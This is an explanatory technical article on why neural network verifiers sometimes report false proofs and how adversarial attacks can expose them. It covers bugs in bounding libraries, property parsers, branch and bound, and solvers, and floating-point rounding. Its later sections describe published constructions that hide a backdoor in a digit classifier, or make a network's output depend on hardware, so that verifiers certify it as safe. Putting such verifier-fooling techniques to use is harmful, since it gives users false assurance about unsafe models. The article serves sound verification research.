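# Soundness errors in neural network verifiers and the use of adversarial attacks to catch them

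## What a verifier claims, and why a wrong proof is hard to notice

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given region. The region might contain all slightly altered copies of one photograph, and the specification might be that an image classifier gives every copy the same label. For a network that issues turn advice to aircraft, the region might be a range of distances and headings. Testing cannot settle such questions because each test covers one input, and even a small region holds more inputs than anyone could run. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives this limitation as the reason for formal proof in car control, avionics and medical diagnosis.

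Verifiers can have bugs, and occasionally one reports a proof of something false, which is called a soundness error. This can do more harm than a crash because the wrong answer looks exactly like a right one, so people who rely on the proof have no reason to keep looking for the failure.

### The question and the four possible answers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the verification problem in a compact form. Let C be the region of allowed inputs, and let h(x) be a single number, computed from the network's output on input x, that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. The verifier has to establish that

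for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

A counterexample is any x in C with h(x) ≤ 0. One is enough to sink the property.

Researchers most often study robustness around one image. Given an image x₀ with correct class y and a small number ε, the region C is a box containing every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. The function h is the network's score for class y minus its highest score for any other class. If h is positive over the whole box, no change of that size can flip the label. The images in the box look nearly identical to a person, but there are far too many for a computer to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image (a tiny colour photograph from a standard data set) consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε at 1/255, which is a single brightness step, the box holds 3 to the power 3,072 images even if only whole steps are allowed. That number has 1,466 digits.

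Much of the field's vocabulary comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Tools compete on instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Networks come as ONNX files, a common exchange format for trained models, and properties come as VNN-LIB files, which list constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Developers submit their tools with scripts to install and start them, and the organisers run everything on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances over 553 networks, and a wrong answer lost fifteen times as many points as a right one earned.

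Newcomers can easily misread a verifier's answers, because a VNN-LIB file lists the constraints that a counterexample must satisfy. To check whether a network always scores class 0 above class 1, a user writes down the input ranges and then the violation, "Y0 ≤ Y1". The verifier looks for an input that satisfies all of these constraints. "Sat", for satisfiable, therefore means that such an input exists and the property is violated, while "unsat" means that the property holds.

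| Answer | What it means for the property | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| sat | violated | a counterexample |
| unsat | holds on the whole region | normally nothing |
| unknown | undecided: the tool's method was inconclusive | nothing |
| timeout | undecided: the time limit ran out | nothing |

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "unsat". It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. Soundness or completeness alone is not worth much, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "unsat" is complete. A false proof is an "unsat" result on an instance that has a counterexample.

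Verifying networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, is NP-complete, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that a complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case. Soundness requires no extra computation in theory, because the standard methods are sound by mathematical argument. But that argument covers only the algorithm, and Zhou and colleagues point out that its implementation may contain bugs that break the guarantee.

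### From a quick attack to a proof

Most strong verifiers try the quickest methods first. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. The tool begins with an adversarial attack, a fast search for a counterexample. If the attack finds one, the tool answers "sat" and stops. Otherwise it computes bounds on the network's output over the whole region. If those bounds are too loose to settle the answer, it splits the region into pieces and bounds each one, until every piece is proved, a counterexample turns up or the budget runs out.

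The middle stage is bound propagation, and a network small enough for pencil and paper shows how it works. Let there be two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

- r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h = 3.5 − r₁ − r₂

The simplest method carries an interval through each layer. The lower end of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper end is calculated the opposite way. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so r₁ and r₂ lie in [0, 2]. Both have negative weights in h, so the lower end of h is 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, and the upper end is 3.5. Since the interval extends below zero, the method cannot prove that h is positive, but it hasn't found a violation either.

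In fact the property holds by a wide margin. r₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and r₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. When both units are active, their sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The sum is also at most 2 when only one is active, so h never drops below 1.5. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this because it treats r₁ and r₂ as unrelated. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the problem with the same two expressions, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The total of the two is exactly 2x₁ and lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], which is twice as wide, and the excess compounds over many layers.

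Linear bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, keeps track of the shared inputs. It bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines. If a ReLU's input a ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, then ReLU(a) ≤ (a − l)·u/(u − l). Here l = −2 and u = 2, so each r is at most half its input plus 1. Adding the two upper bounds cancels x₂ and gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. So h ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can answer "unsat". The true minimum of h is 1.5, but the proof is still valid because a lower bound only has to be no greater than the true minimum.

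On larger networks even linear bounds often fail, and verifiers then use branch and bound. If the toy verifier had only intervals, it could cut the square in half at x₁ = 0. On the left half both incoming values lie in [−2, 1], so each r is at most 1 and h ≥ 1.5. On the right half the lower bound on h is still −0.5, so the verifier would cut that half again at x₂ = 0. In the upper quarter r₁ can reach 2 but r₂ only 1, which gives h ≥ 0.5, and the lower quarter gives the same bound by symmetry. The three boxes cover the whole region, and each has its own proof.

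Many tools instead split on the ReLU units, with one case where a unit is active and one where it outputs zero. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation. Li and colleagues describe runs in which α,β-CROWN works on tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. Every sub-box has to close before the tool may answer "unsat", so one bad bound or one sub-box lost in the bookkeeping can produce a false proof.

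### How the attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put it forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD starts from a point in the region, often a random one, and computes the gradient of h, which is how h responds to a small change in each input. It then moves every input by a fixed step in the direction that lowers h, using only the sign of the gradient. If the step leaves the region, PGD moves to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point.

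If the constant in the toy network is changed from 3.5 to 1.5, the property becomes false. Suppose an attack starts at (0.2, 0.1) with a step of 0.5. Both units are active, so h equals 1.5 − 2x₁, which is 1.1 at this point and depends only on x₁. The first step leads to (0.7, 0.1), where h is 0.1. The second would lead to (1.2, 0.1), which is outside the square, so the attack moves the point back to (1, 0.1). There h is −0.5, so the attack has found a counterexample after two steps.

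If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0.1) instead, it never moves, because both units output zero there and still do after small changes to the inputs, so the gradient is zero. A quarter of the square is flat like this. Practitioners therefore restart PGD from many random points, which would make the search succeed almost immediately on this network.

Real networks are harder to attack, though often only slightly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary image classifier with no special defences was fooled after a median of three steps. Some images took thousands, however, and the usual recommendation is to allow at least 1,000. The paper also found that a failing attack has often entered a loop, repeating the same few points on the edge of the box. Because each step follows a fixed rule, the loop never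 ends, so the attack can stop early without missing anything on that path. This applies only to the path from that one starting point, and the rest of the box remains unexamined.

A long series of failed attacks is harder to interpret. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods will rarely find points with much higher loss than PGD does, which seems reasonable for ordinarily trained networks. But they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. Failed attacks therefore can't establish the property a verifier claims, because a single isolated counterexample would make it false.

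### Why a counterexample is easy to check and a proof is not

When a tool answers "sat", it also returns an input as a counterexample. Anyone can confirm that the input lies in the region, run the network on it once and check whether the output violates the property. If it does, the counterexample is valid even if the tool found it through a broken algorithm or a lucky guess. Rounding can make the result unclear when a case lies right on the boundary, but such cases are few.

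An "unsat" comes with no such evidence. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a solver's output as either a satisfying input or a judgement that the query is unsatisfiable, so this asymmetry is part of the standard. On the toy network with the constant 1.5, correct interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5, and the tool should go on to split. If a programmer mixed up the two ends of the interval for negative weights, the program would compute 1.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.5, find it positive and print "unsat". The user would see the same word that a correct run prints for the network with the constant 3.5.

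*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) gives a reason from complexity theory why verifiers don't simply attach a short justification to every verdict. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so every "yes" has short evidence, which is the counterexample itself. A method that gave equally short evidence for every "no" would prove that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and it may well be that no such method exists. Most verifiers supply only the verdict. Some also write out a proof for a second program to check, but the size of that proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

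A sceptical user's remaining option is to attack the network. If the attack finds a counterexample to an instance that a verifier has marked "unsat", the proof is wrong, whatever the verifier did internally. If it finds nothing with the chosen starting points and number of steps, the proof is not confirmed, because "unsat" is a claim about every point in the region and an attack visits only a few thousand of them. Attacks are still worth running, and Doldo and colleagues consider them necessary even where a provable method is available, as a check on the code that does the proving.

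One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, openly ignored this distinction. It samples points across the region, refines the most promising ones, and answers "unsat" if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues report 204 "unsat" answers from SobolBox and list them in the same column as those from the other entrants.

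Benchmark design can unintentionally make wrong proofs harder to notice. Designers tend to remove instances with easy counterexamples, because these do little to test a verifier's ability to prove. For a set of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture of language models) that entered the competition in 2023, the α,β-CROWN team kept only images on which a strong attack, PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, had found no counterexample. Marabou, another well-established verifier, reported proofs for all the remaining instances, and no participant could produce a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that those proofs later turned out to be unsound.

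Comparing tools can expose some wrong proofs. If one tool answers "unsat" and another produces a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. If no tool produces one, there is no known correct answer to check against, which Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, name as the basic limitation of existing benchmarks. Comparison is also weakest where it would be most useful, on proofs that require complex methods. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, runs a PGD attack followed by bound propagation, with no branching. In the regular track it gave 1,007 "sat" answers, about 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 "unsat" answers against 1,982. Most of the additional proofs from α,β-CROWN, the winner, came from its more complex methods, which involve more code that could be wrong and which fewer rivals can match. Even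 when these two tools agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, and a mistake in it could cause errors in both.

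## Programming errors that produce false proofs

auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple share, has in fact contained such a mistake. It concerned average pooling, a common layer in image classifiers, and it led two leading verifiers to report false proofs. It is also one of the few cases where the cause of a false proof is public. In several others, outsiders know only that the answer was wrong.

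A bug endangers soundness if it makes the computed range of outputs too narrow or drops part of the input region. The verifier can then prove false properties, and its developers may not notice because the tool seems to perform well. A bug that makes the range too wide doesn't threaten soundness, but it stops the verifier from proving some true properties, and developers notice because the tool performs badly.

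### A hidden assumption about average pooling

Average pooling slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. Each value counts toward only one average if the two are equal, because the windows lie side by side, but it can count toward several if the stride is smaller and the windows overlap.

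According to its documentation, auto_LiRPA automatically derives bounds for general networks written in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. This requires a rule for every type of layer. Zhou and colleagues found that the library's rule for average pooling assumed that the stride equaled the kernel size, which is PyTorch's default. When a network's pooling windows overlapped, the library returned incorrect bounds without warning.

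A small invented example illustrates the effect (the library's actual code is more complicated). Three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each lie between −1 and 1. The pooling layer has kernel size 2 and stride 1, so it has two outputs:

- y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2
- y₂ = (x₂ + x₃)/2

The property is that y₁ + y₂ stays below 1.8. The sum is x₁/2 + x₂ + x₃/2, which reaches 2 at (1, 1, 1), so the property is false. A verifier that works backwards from the sum to the inputs should add two halves for x₂, one from each window. Code that treats the windows as non-overlapping counts only one half, because it assigns x₂ to a single window. It computes x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₃/2, finds a maximum of 1.5 and reports "unsat".

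The same faulty code gives a valid but loose upper bound if the property concerns y₁ − y₂ instead. Here x₂ cancels, so the true maximum is 1, while code that counts x₂ only in the first window computes 1.5. The same bug can therefore produce a false proof on one network and only a weaker result on another, depending on the signs of the later weights.

An attack would find the counterexample at (1, 1, 1) immediately, because raising any input raises the sum. A verifier that attacks first would therefore return "sat" and never run the faulty rule. The error appears only on instances where the attack fails and the verifier has to rely on its bounds.

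Zhou and colleagues encountered the bug on networks in which they had planted counterexamples that attacks miss. On a pooling network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN falsely reported proofs for all nine instances when it split on ReLU units and for six when it split the input region. NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, falsely reported nine and three, respectively. On a second network, with one planted counterexample, both tools gave a false proof under either setting. On a third, with ten, neither tool gave a false proof. PyRAT and two versions of Marabou produced no false proofs on any of the pooling networks.

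NeuralSAT had the same fault because it also computed its bounds with auto_LiRPA. On instances of the pooling networks without planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for 70 to 75 percent, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. A comparison on those instances alone would have made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT look far better than the other two. Zhou and colleagues mark these reported proofs as probably unsound.

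They passed their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the rule, and both verifiers adopted the corrected version. The fix does not correct proofs already produced with the old code, so networks with overlapping average pooling need to be verified again.

### Two tools that agree and are both wrong

With ReLU splitting, NeuralSAT would have confirmed all nine of α,β-CROWN's false proofs, so using it as a second check would not have exposed the errors. Agreement between two verifiers is evidence only to the extent that they can fail independently, and these two could not fail independently on a pooling layer.

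Verifiers differ in how independent they are of one another. Bright, an entrant in the 2026 competition, implements published bound-propagation methods in JAX, a different framework from the one auto_LiRPA uses. A coding error in auto_LiRPA would not carry over to Bright, though an error in the published mathematics would. n2v is a Python reimplementation of the older MATLAB tool NNV by the same four people. Its code is new, but it could easily repeat a misunderstanding about some layer. Some verifiers also share optimisation software. In the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, six of the thirteen entrants list the commercial solver Gurobi, two of them as an option.

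Teams still have reason to share code rather than write everything themselves. Shared code gets more use and more testing, and in the pooling case one correction fixed two verifiers.

### Errors in the rules for other layers

Like some verifiers, ONNX Runtime, the standard program for executing ONNX networks, has mishandled padding in average pooling. In an example from a code change shown on SemanticDiff, a code-review site, the input is a 2 × 2 image of ones with a row of zeros added at the bottom and a column of zeros at the right. Averaging over 2 × 2 windows, zeros included, should give 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.25 in the bottom row. The runtime gave 1 and 0.5 in both rows because the code read the wrong entry in the list of padding sizes. A second change on SemanticDiff concerns the GPU version, which ignored padding at the bottom and right and in one test returned 71 instead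 of 17.75.

These faults are in the software that runs the network, not in the verifier, but they can still invalidate a proof. A verifier with the correct pooling rule could prove that the bottom-left output never exceeds 0.6, and the faulty runtime would still output 1.

Some errors are simpler, such as a plus sign where a minus belongs. ConstraintFlow is a small programming language for writing each layer's bounding rule, with a checker that decides whether the rule is sound. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) tested the checker by putting random errors into existing rules: plus became minus, max became min, an upper bound replaced a lower one, or the rule referred to the wrong neuron. The checker detected unsound rules for every type of layer operation, usually in under a second for simple operations. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes how such a check can cover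 all networks up to a certain size. The check replaces the concrete network with a symbolic one that represents any network within set limits, then uses a general-purpose logic solver to decide whether the rule is sound.

Such a check would catch the mixed-up interval ends from the toy network with the constant 1.5, but it probably would not have caught the pooling bug. The formula for bounding an average was correct, and the error was in deciding which values belonged to which window. The tool does this outside the rule, in the ordinary code that reads the network and connects its layers.

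### Misread properties and network files

A verifier whose mathematics is correct can still give a false proof if it parses the property incorrectly. The first version of VNN-LIB, the format for specifying properties, made this mistake easy. It had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in the syntax that the tools accepted. Roy and colleagues, who designed the second version, say that solvers ended up with incompatible variants of the format.

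A parser that misreads a property can cause a verifier to produce a false proof. In an invented example, an image belongs to class 0 and there are two other classes. The property file defines a violation as "Y1 ≥ Y0 or Y2 ≥ Y0", since either condition is enough to change the label. If the parser joins the conditions with "and" instead, the verifier searches for an input on which both other classes score at least as high as class 0. An input that scores 2, 3 and 1 for classes 0, 1 and 2 is misclassified, but the verifier no longer counts it as a violation and can therefore "prove" the property even though such an input exists.

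Confusing "≤" with "<" can also change the answer. If the constant in the toy network of the previous section is 2, then h falls to exactly 0 along the edge where x₁ = 1. When a file defines counterexamples by h ≤ 0, the points on that edge qualify, but a parser that reads the condition as h < 0 leaves no counterexamples. Agate, one of the 2026 entrants, used its own parser, which did not yet support strict inequalities. If a tool silently substitutes a similar symbol for one it doesn't recognize, it may report a false proof, whereas stopping with an error message would only lose it one instance.

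Input numbering is a third source of errors. Version 1.0 names the inputs X0, X1, X2 and so on, even when the input is an image with rows and columns. Python programs normally number array entries row by row, while MATLAB, the language of NNV, numbers them column by column, so X1 may be the second pixel of the first row or the first pixel of the second row. If the specification and the verifier use different orders, the verifier applies limits to the wrong pixels.

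Errors in how a verifier reads its input files tend to affect many instances at once, because the instances of a benchmark usually follow one template. If a verifier's results differ from those of all other tools on a whole benchmark but match them elsewhere, the cause is more likely a file-reading error than a miscalculated bound.

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. A file in the new format starts with its version number, then declares each network with the shape and number type of every input and output, and then lists the constraints. The pixel at row 0, column 2 is now written X[0,2]. A type checker rejects any index that falls outside the declared shape or omits a dimension, and any comparison between different number types. The standard also defines mathematically what a file means, which version 1.0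 did not.

Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs for consistency. They also supply a parser and type checker in C++ that programs in Python and Julia can call, so teams no longer have to write their own. The new format can also describe several networks in one file. Previously, people who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

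The standard removes much of the room for misreading, but not all of it. It matches declared inputs to the network's inputs by order, so the type checker cannot detect a swap between two inputs of the same shape and type. The tools also now share a parser, and a bug in it would cause the same misreading in all of them. Developers can now check the parser against a precise definition, which they could not do before.

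Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB cannot fix the meaning of the network file, because ONNX has no formal definition of what its layers compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore leaves the network's behaviour to be defined by a future ONNX standard. It would not have prevented the pooling error, since auto_LiRPA misinterpreted the network rather than the property. The old parsers are also still in use. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and tools went back to 1.0 when they encountered something in 2.0 that they did not recognise.

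### A case lost during branch and bound

When a verifier splits an instance into cases, it keeps a list of the open cases and returns "unsat" when the list is empty. The list doesn't record why a case was removed, so a case dropped by mistake looks the same as a proved one.

Losing a single region is enough to produce a false proof for the toy network with the constant 1.5. All its counterexamples have x₁ of at least 0.5, so they lie in the right half of the square. A verifier that uses intervals and splits at x₁ = 0 cannot settle either half at first. It then splits the left half at x₂ = 0 and proves both quarters, with h at least 0.5 in each. If the right half has meanwhile been dropped from the list, perhaps because an error during its calculation made the program skip to the next item, no regions remain open and the tool returns "unsat", even though every bound it computed was correct.

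Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced this kind of error by modifying α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of the new cases at each round of splitting. They then ran both tools on four small networks with planted counterexamples. The first false proof appeared only when the share reached between 38 and 45 percent, depending on the network and the tool, so a verifier that discarded a third of the new cases each round could still pass this test.

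The likely reason is that each split turns one case into two, so the list of open cases keeps growing if the verifier loses fewer than half of them and proves only a few. The verifier then runs out of time before the list is empty, so it reports a timeout instead of a false proof. On an easier instance, it may prove nearly every case until only the one with the counterexample is open, and losing that case is then enough to produce a false proof. A bug that rarely drops cases could therefore stay hidden on hard test networks and cause false proofs on easy ones.

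### An external solver's answer taken for more than it is

Some verifiers pass part of the work to a general optimisation program such as Gurobi or the free solver GLPK. The verifier describes the network as a set of constraints and has the solver minimise h. If the solver stops early, it may return both the smallest value it has found so far and a lower bound that no solution can go below. Only the lower bound can support a proof. If the smallest value found is 0.3 and the lower bound is −0.4, the true minimum could still be negative, but a verifier that uses the wrong number will treat the minimum as positive and return "unsat".

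A verifier can also produce a false proof by mishandling the solver's status report. A solver may return no solution because none exists, because it ran out of time, or because it had numerical difficulties. If the verifier's code treats all three cases as "no solution exists", it will report a proof even when the solver's result was inconclusive.

Programming errors probably caused Marabou's false proofs on vision transformers in 2023. Zhou and colleagues tested the same version on their own networks. It falsely proved all ten planted instances on a network with tanh units (smooth S-shaped functions) and 19 of 20 on two small transformers, but produced no false proofs on their convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. When errors occur mainly with certain layers, the cause is probably in code that only those layers use. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to the part of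 Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, but the exact cause remains unknown.

Even a verifier that interprets its solver's output correctly depends on that output being right. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) classed three early verifiers, Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock, as unsound because their solvers calculate with rounded numbers.

### Sampled ranges used as bounds

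A verifier can produce a false proof if it treats the range of outputs from sampled inputs as a bound, as SobolBox does, because the true range may be wider. Suppose a program samples the toy network with the constant 1.5 at nine points, with x₁ and x₂ each at −0.4, 0 or 0.4. The sampled values of h run from 0.7 to 1.5, but the true range is −0.5 to 1.5. If the program takes 0.7 as the minimum, it will report a proof of a false property.

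Developers can distinguish a sampled range from valid bounds by running the tool with more computation. A sampled range lies inside the true range and widens as samples are added, while valid bounds enclose the true range and tighten. If a tool's claimed minimum drops when it takes more samples, the earlier figure was not a valid lower bound. A single network output outside the claimed range also proves that the range is wrong.

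Statistical methods are more of a borderline case. For larger networks, the MATLAB tool NNV includes one called conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to set a range that will contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. NNV's developers say that this gives only probabilistic guarantees. The range may be useful if inputs are random, but it does not rule out a rare counterexample that an attacker could search for. VNN-COMP does not let tools answer that a property "very probably holds", so a tool that uses the method must either report "unknown" or report a stronger result than it has established. Ladner and colleagues' totals do not separate proofs by method, so they do not show how many of NNV's "unsat" answers, if any, rely on conformal prediction.

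### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Developers who learn of a false proof still have to find the bug, and the network that triggered it may have thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work by trying to shrink a network on which two verifiers disagree. One kind of step replaces each ReLU that is active on the known counterexample with a copy of its input and each inactive one with zero, which allows the tool to merge two layers into one. Another kind merges two neurons. After each step, the tool runs both verifiers again and keeps the smaller network only if the suspect verifier still gives a wrong counterexample or disagrees with the other.

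Elsaleh and Katz applied this method to 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. It shrank the networks by 96.8 percent on average. Most were aircraft-advisory networks with 310 neurons, which it reduced to between 6 and 13 neurons.

Six of the 13 networks were left with only an input layer and an output layer. Such a network has no ReLUs and is just a few linear formulas, so the verifier cannot have bounded a ReLU wrongly or lost a ReLU case. Unless the shrinking uncovered a second bug, the fault must have been in something more basic, such as reading the files, doing the linear arithmetic, calling a solver or outputting the counterexample. Elsaleh and Katz do not identify the bugs or say how many of the 13 wrong answers were false proofs.

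## Rounding errors and the network that is actually deployed

A verifier with none of these bugs can still certify an unsafe network. Its proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the verifier and the network both compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Rounding can make the verifier's bounds slightly too narrow. It can also move the network's output away from the exact value that the proof describes, so even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs.

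### How the order of addition changes a sum

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2 to the power 24), but just above that it can represent only the even ones. If ω is 16,777,216, the sum ω + 1 − ω is exactly 1. A computer working from left to right first adds 1 to ω, but the format cannot represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it to ω, subtracts ω and gets 0. If it calculates ω − ω first and then adds 1, it gets 1. With 64-bit numbers both orders give 1, but the results differ again once ω reaches 2 to the power 53.

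A network's layers consist mostly of long sums, and graphics processors split each sum among many cores. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations on untrusted hardware, gives three reasons why deployed systems don't always reproduce their own results: the order of parallel additions, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling. Usually the results differ only around the sixth or seventh digit, but the difference matters when two class scores are almost equal or when the network contains very large numbers that are supposed to cancel.

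### Two early constructions

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, turned this kind of sum into a switch. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into an optimisation problem and passes it to a solver such as Gurobi. The network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its key unit computes

ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1),

where B is 1 as long as x is at most 0.5 and drops below 1 after that. Because ω is enormous (10 to the power 17, for example), even a tiny drop in B makes the sum negative. The unit therefore outputs 1 on the left half of the range and 0 on the right half, and the network assigns the two halves to different classes.

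The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets this right. The solver rearranges the arithmetic in ways that outsiders can't easily trace, and loses the 1. The unit then seems to output 0 everywhere, so MIPVerify reports that the whole range belongs to one class. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 random slopes for B with 17 sizes of ω and three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and every combination produced a false proof.

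They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its predicted digit by one, so it classifies a 3 as a 4. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, so every test image had a counterexample and the correct error rate was 100 percent. MIPVerify reported 4.38 percent, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

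Anyone inspecting a network would be suspicious of a weight of 10^17, so Zombori and colleagues replaced it with a product of much smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 extra layers. With ω at 2^54, these disguised switches still made MIPVerify return wrong results in 92 to 99 percent of cases across all three solvers, and with larger values of ω they did so every time.

Brief trials with other verifiers gave mixed results. The simple switch did not fool ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic. On the network with the backdoor, nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 images as safe, and RefinePoly 33 of 980. RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly, whose developers claim that it accounts for floating point. Neurify reported all 1,000 images it was given as safe, but Zombori and colleagues saw infinite and undefined values among its bounds, so an ordinary bug may be the cause.

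An adversarial attack on the backdoored network would have exposed the problem. PGD with 40 steps succeeded on more than 30 percent of the images, because the original classifier's gradient happened to point towards a brighter top-left pixel. But when Zombori and colleagues replaced the trigger with a pattern over nine pixels, half of them brighter than 0.05 and half darker, the success rate fell below 3 percent, the same as for the clean network.

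Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that MIPVerify could also be wrong about networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained two image classifiers to resist PGD and then looked for inputs on which the verifier's answer hung by a thread:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Changing the brightness factor by less than one ten-millionth would have tipped the verdict.
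2. They used the verifier to find the point in the allowed region where the correct class had almost its smallest lead over the others.
3. They changed the pixels there at random, by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, until rounding alone changed the label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images against five PyTorch implementations of convolution, some for CPUs and some for GPUs. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

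The trick failed on CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN. Its bounds are looser, so it needs a larger margin to certify an image. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically to make CROWN produce a false certification. CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active and computes new weights for the merged layer, so its rounding errors differ from those of the original layers. In this network, the last hidden unit comes as close as possible to activating without doing so, and any output from it above 10⁻⁷ changes the class. CROWN proved that the unit never activates, but rounding errors activated it in all five PyTorch versions.

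Later work extended these attacks to certified radii, the distances an input is guaranteed to be able to move without changing its label. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found counterexamples inside the exact radii of linear models and inside the conservative radius returned by a prominent neural network verifier.

### A correct proof about a different network

A verifier that calculated exactly would have detected the backdoor switch that MIPVerify missed, because the backdoor is present in exact arithmetic. It could still certify an unsafe network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point. It is practically sound if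 its bounds contain the output that the deployed network produces, in an environment that may vary from run to run. The paper proves that the methods verifiers now use to achieve theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis and its variants, do not guarantee practical soundness.

The sum ω + 1 − ω, with ω again at 16,777,216, is enough to see why. Suppose that a verifier bounds it by careful interval arithmetic, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up. The interval depends on how the verifier does the sum:

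| Verifier's calculation | Interval | Contains the exact value, 1 | Contains 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω − ω + 1 in 32 bits | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| ω + 1 − ω in 64 bits | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| ω + 1 − ω in 32 bits | [0, 2] | yes | yes |

All three calculations are theoretically sound. But if the deployed network adds from left to right in 32 bits, it outputs 0, and only the last interval includes that value. Interval arithmetic is guaranteed to include the deployed network's output if it follows the same order of operations at the same precision, but not otherwise. Switching the verifier to 64 bits makes the problem worse here because it gives a tighter interval around a number the network never outputs.

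Because the sum is 1 in some environments and 0 in others, a designer can build a network whose output depends on where it runs. For example, later layers could swap two classes whenever the sum is 0. Szász and colleagues built adversarial networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of floating-point operations. They tested several well-known verifiers on these networks, and all were vulnerable.

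The resulting "unsat" is correct for a network of this kind in exact arithmetic, where the network has no counterexample, but wrong for the same network on the targeted machine, where it has one. To find that counterexample, PGD has to run on the hardware, software and precision of the deployment, because the network is harmless in other environments.

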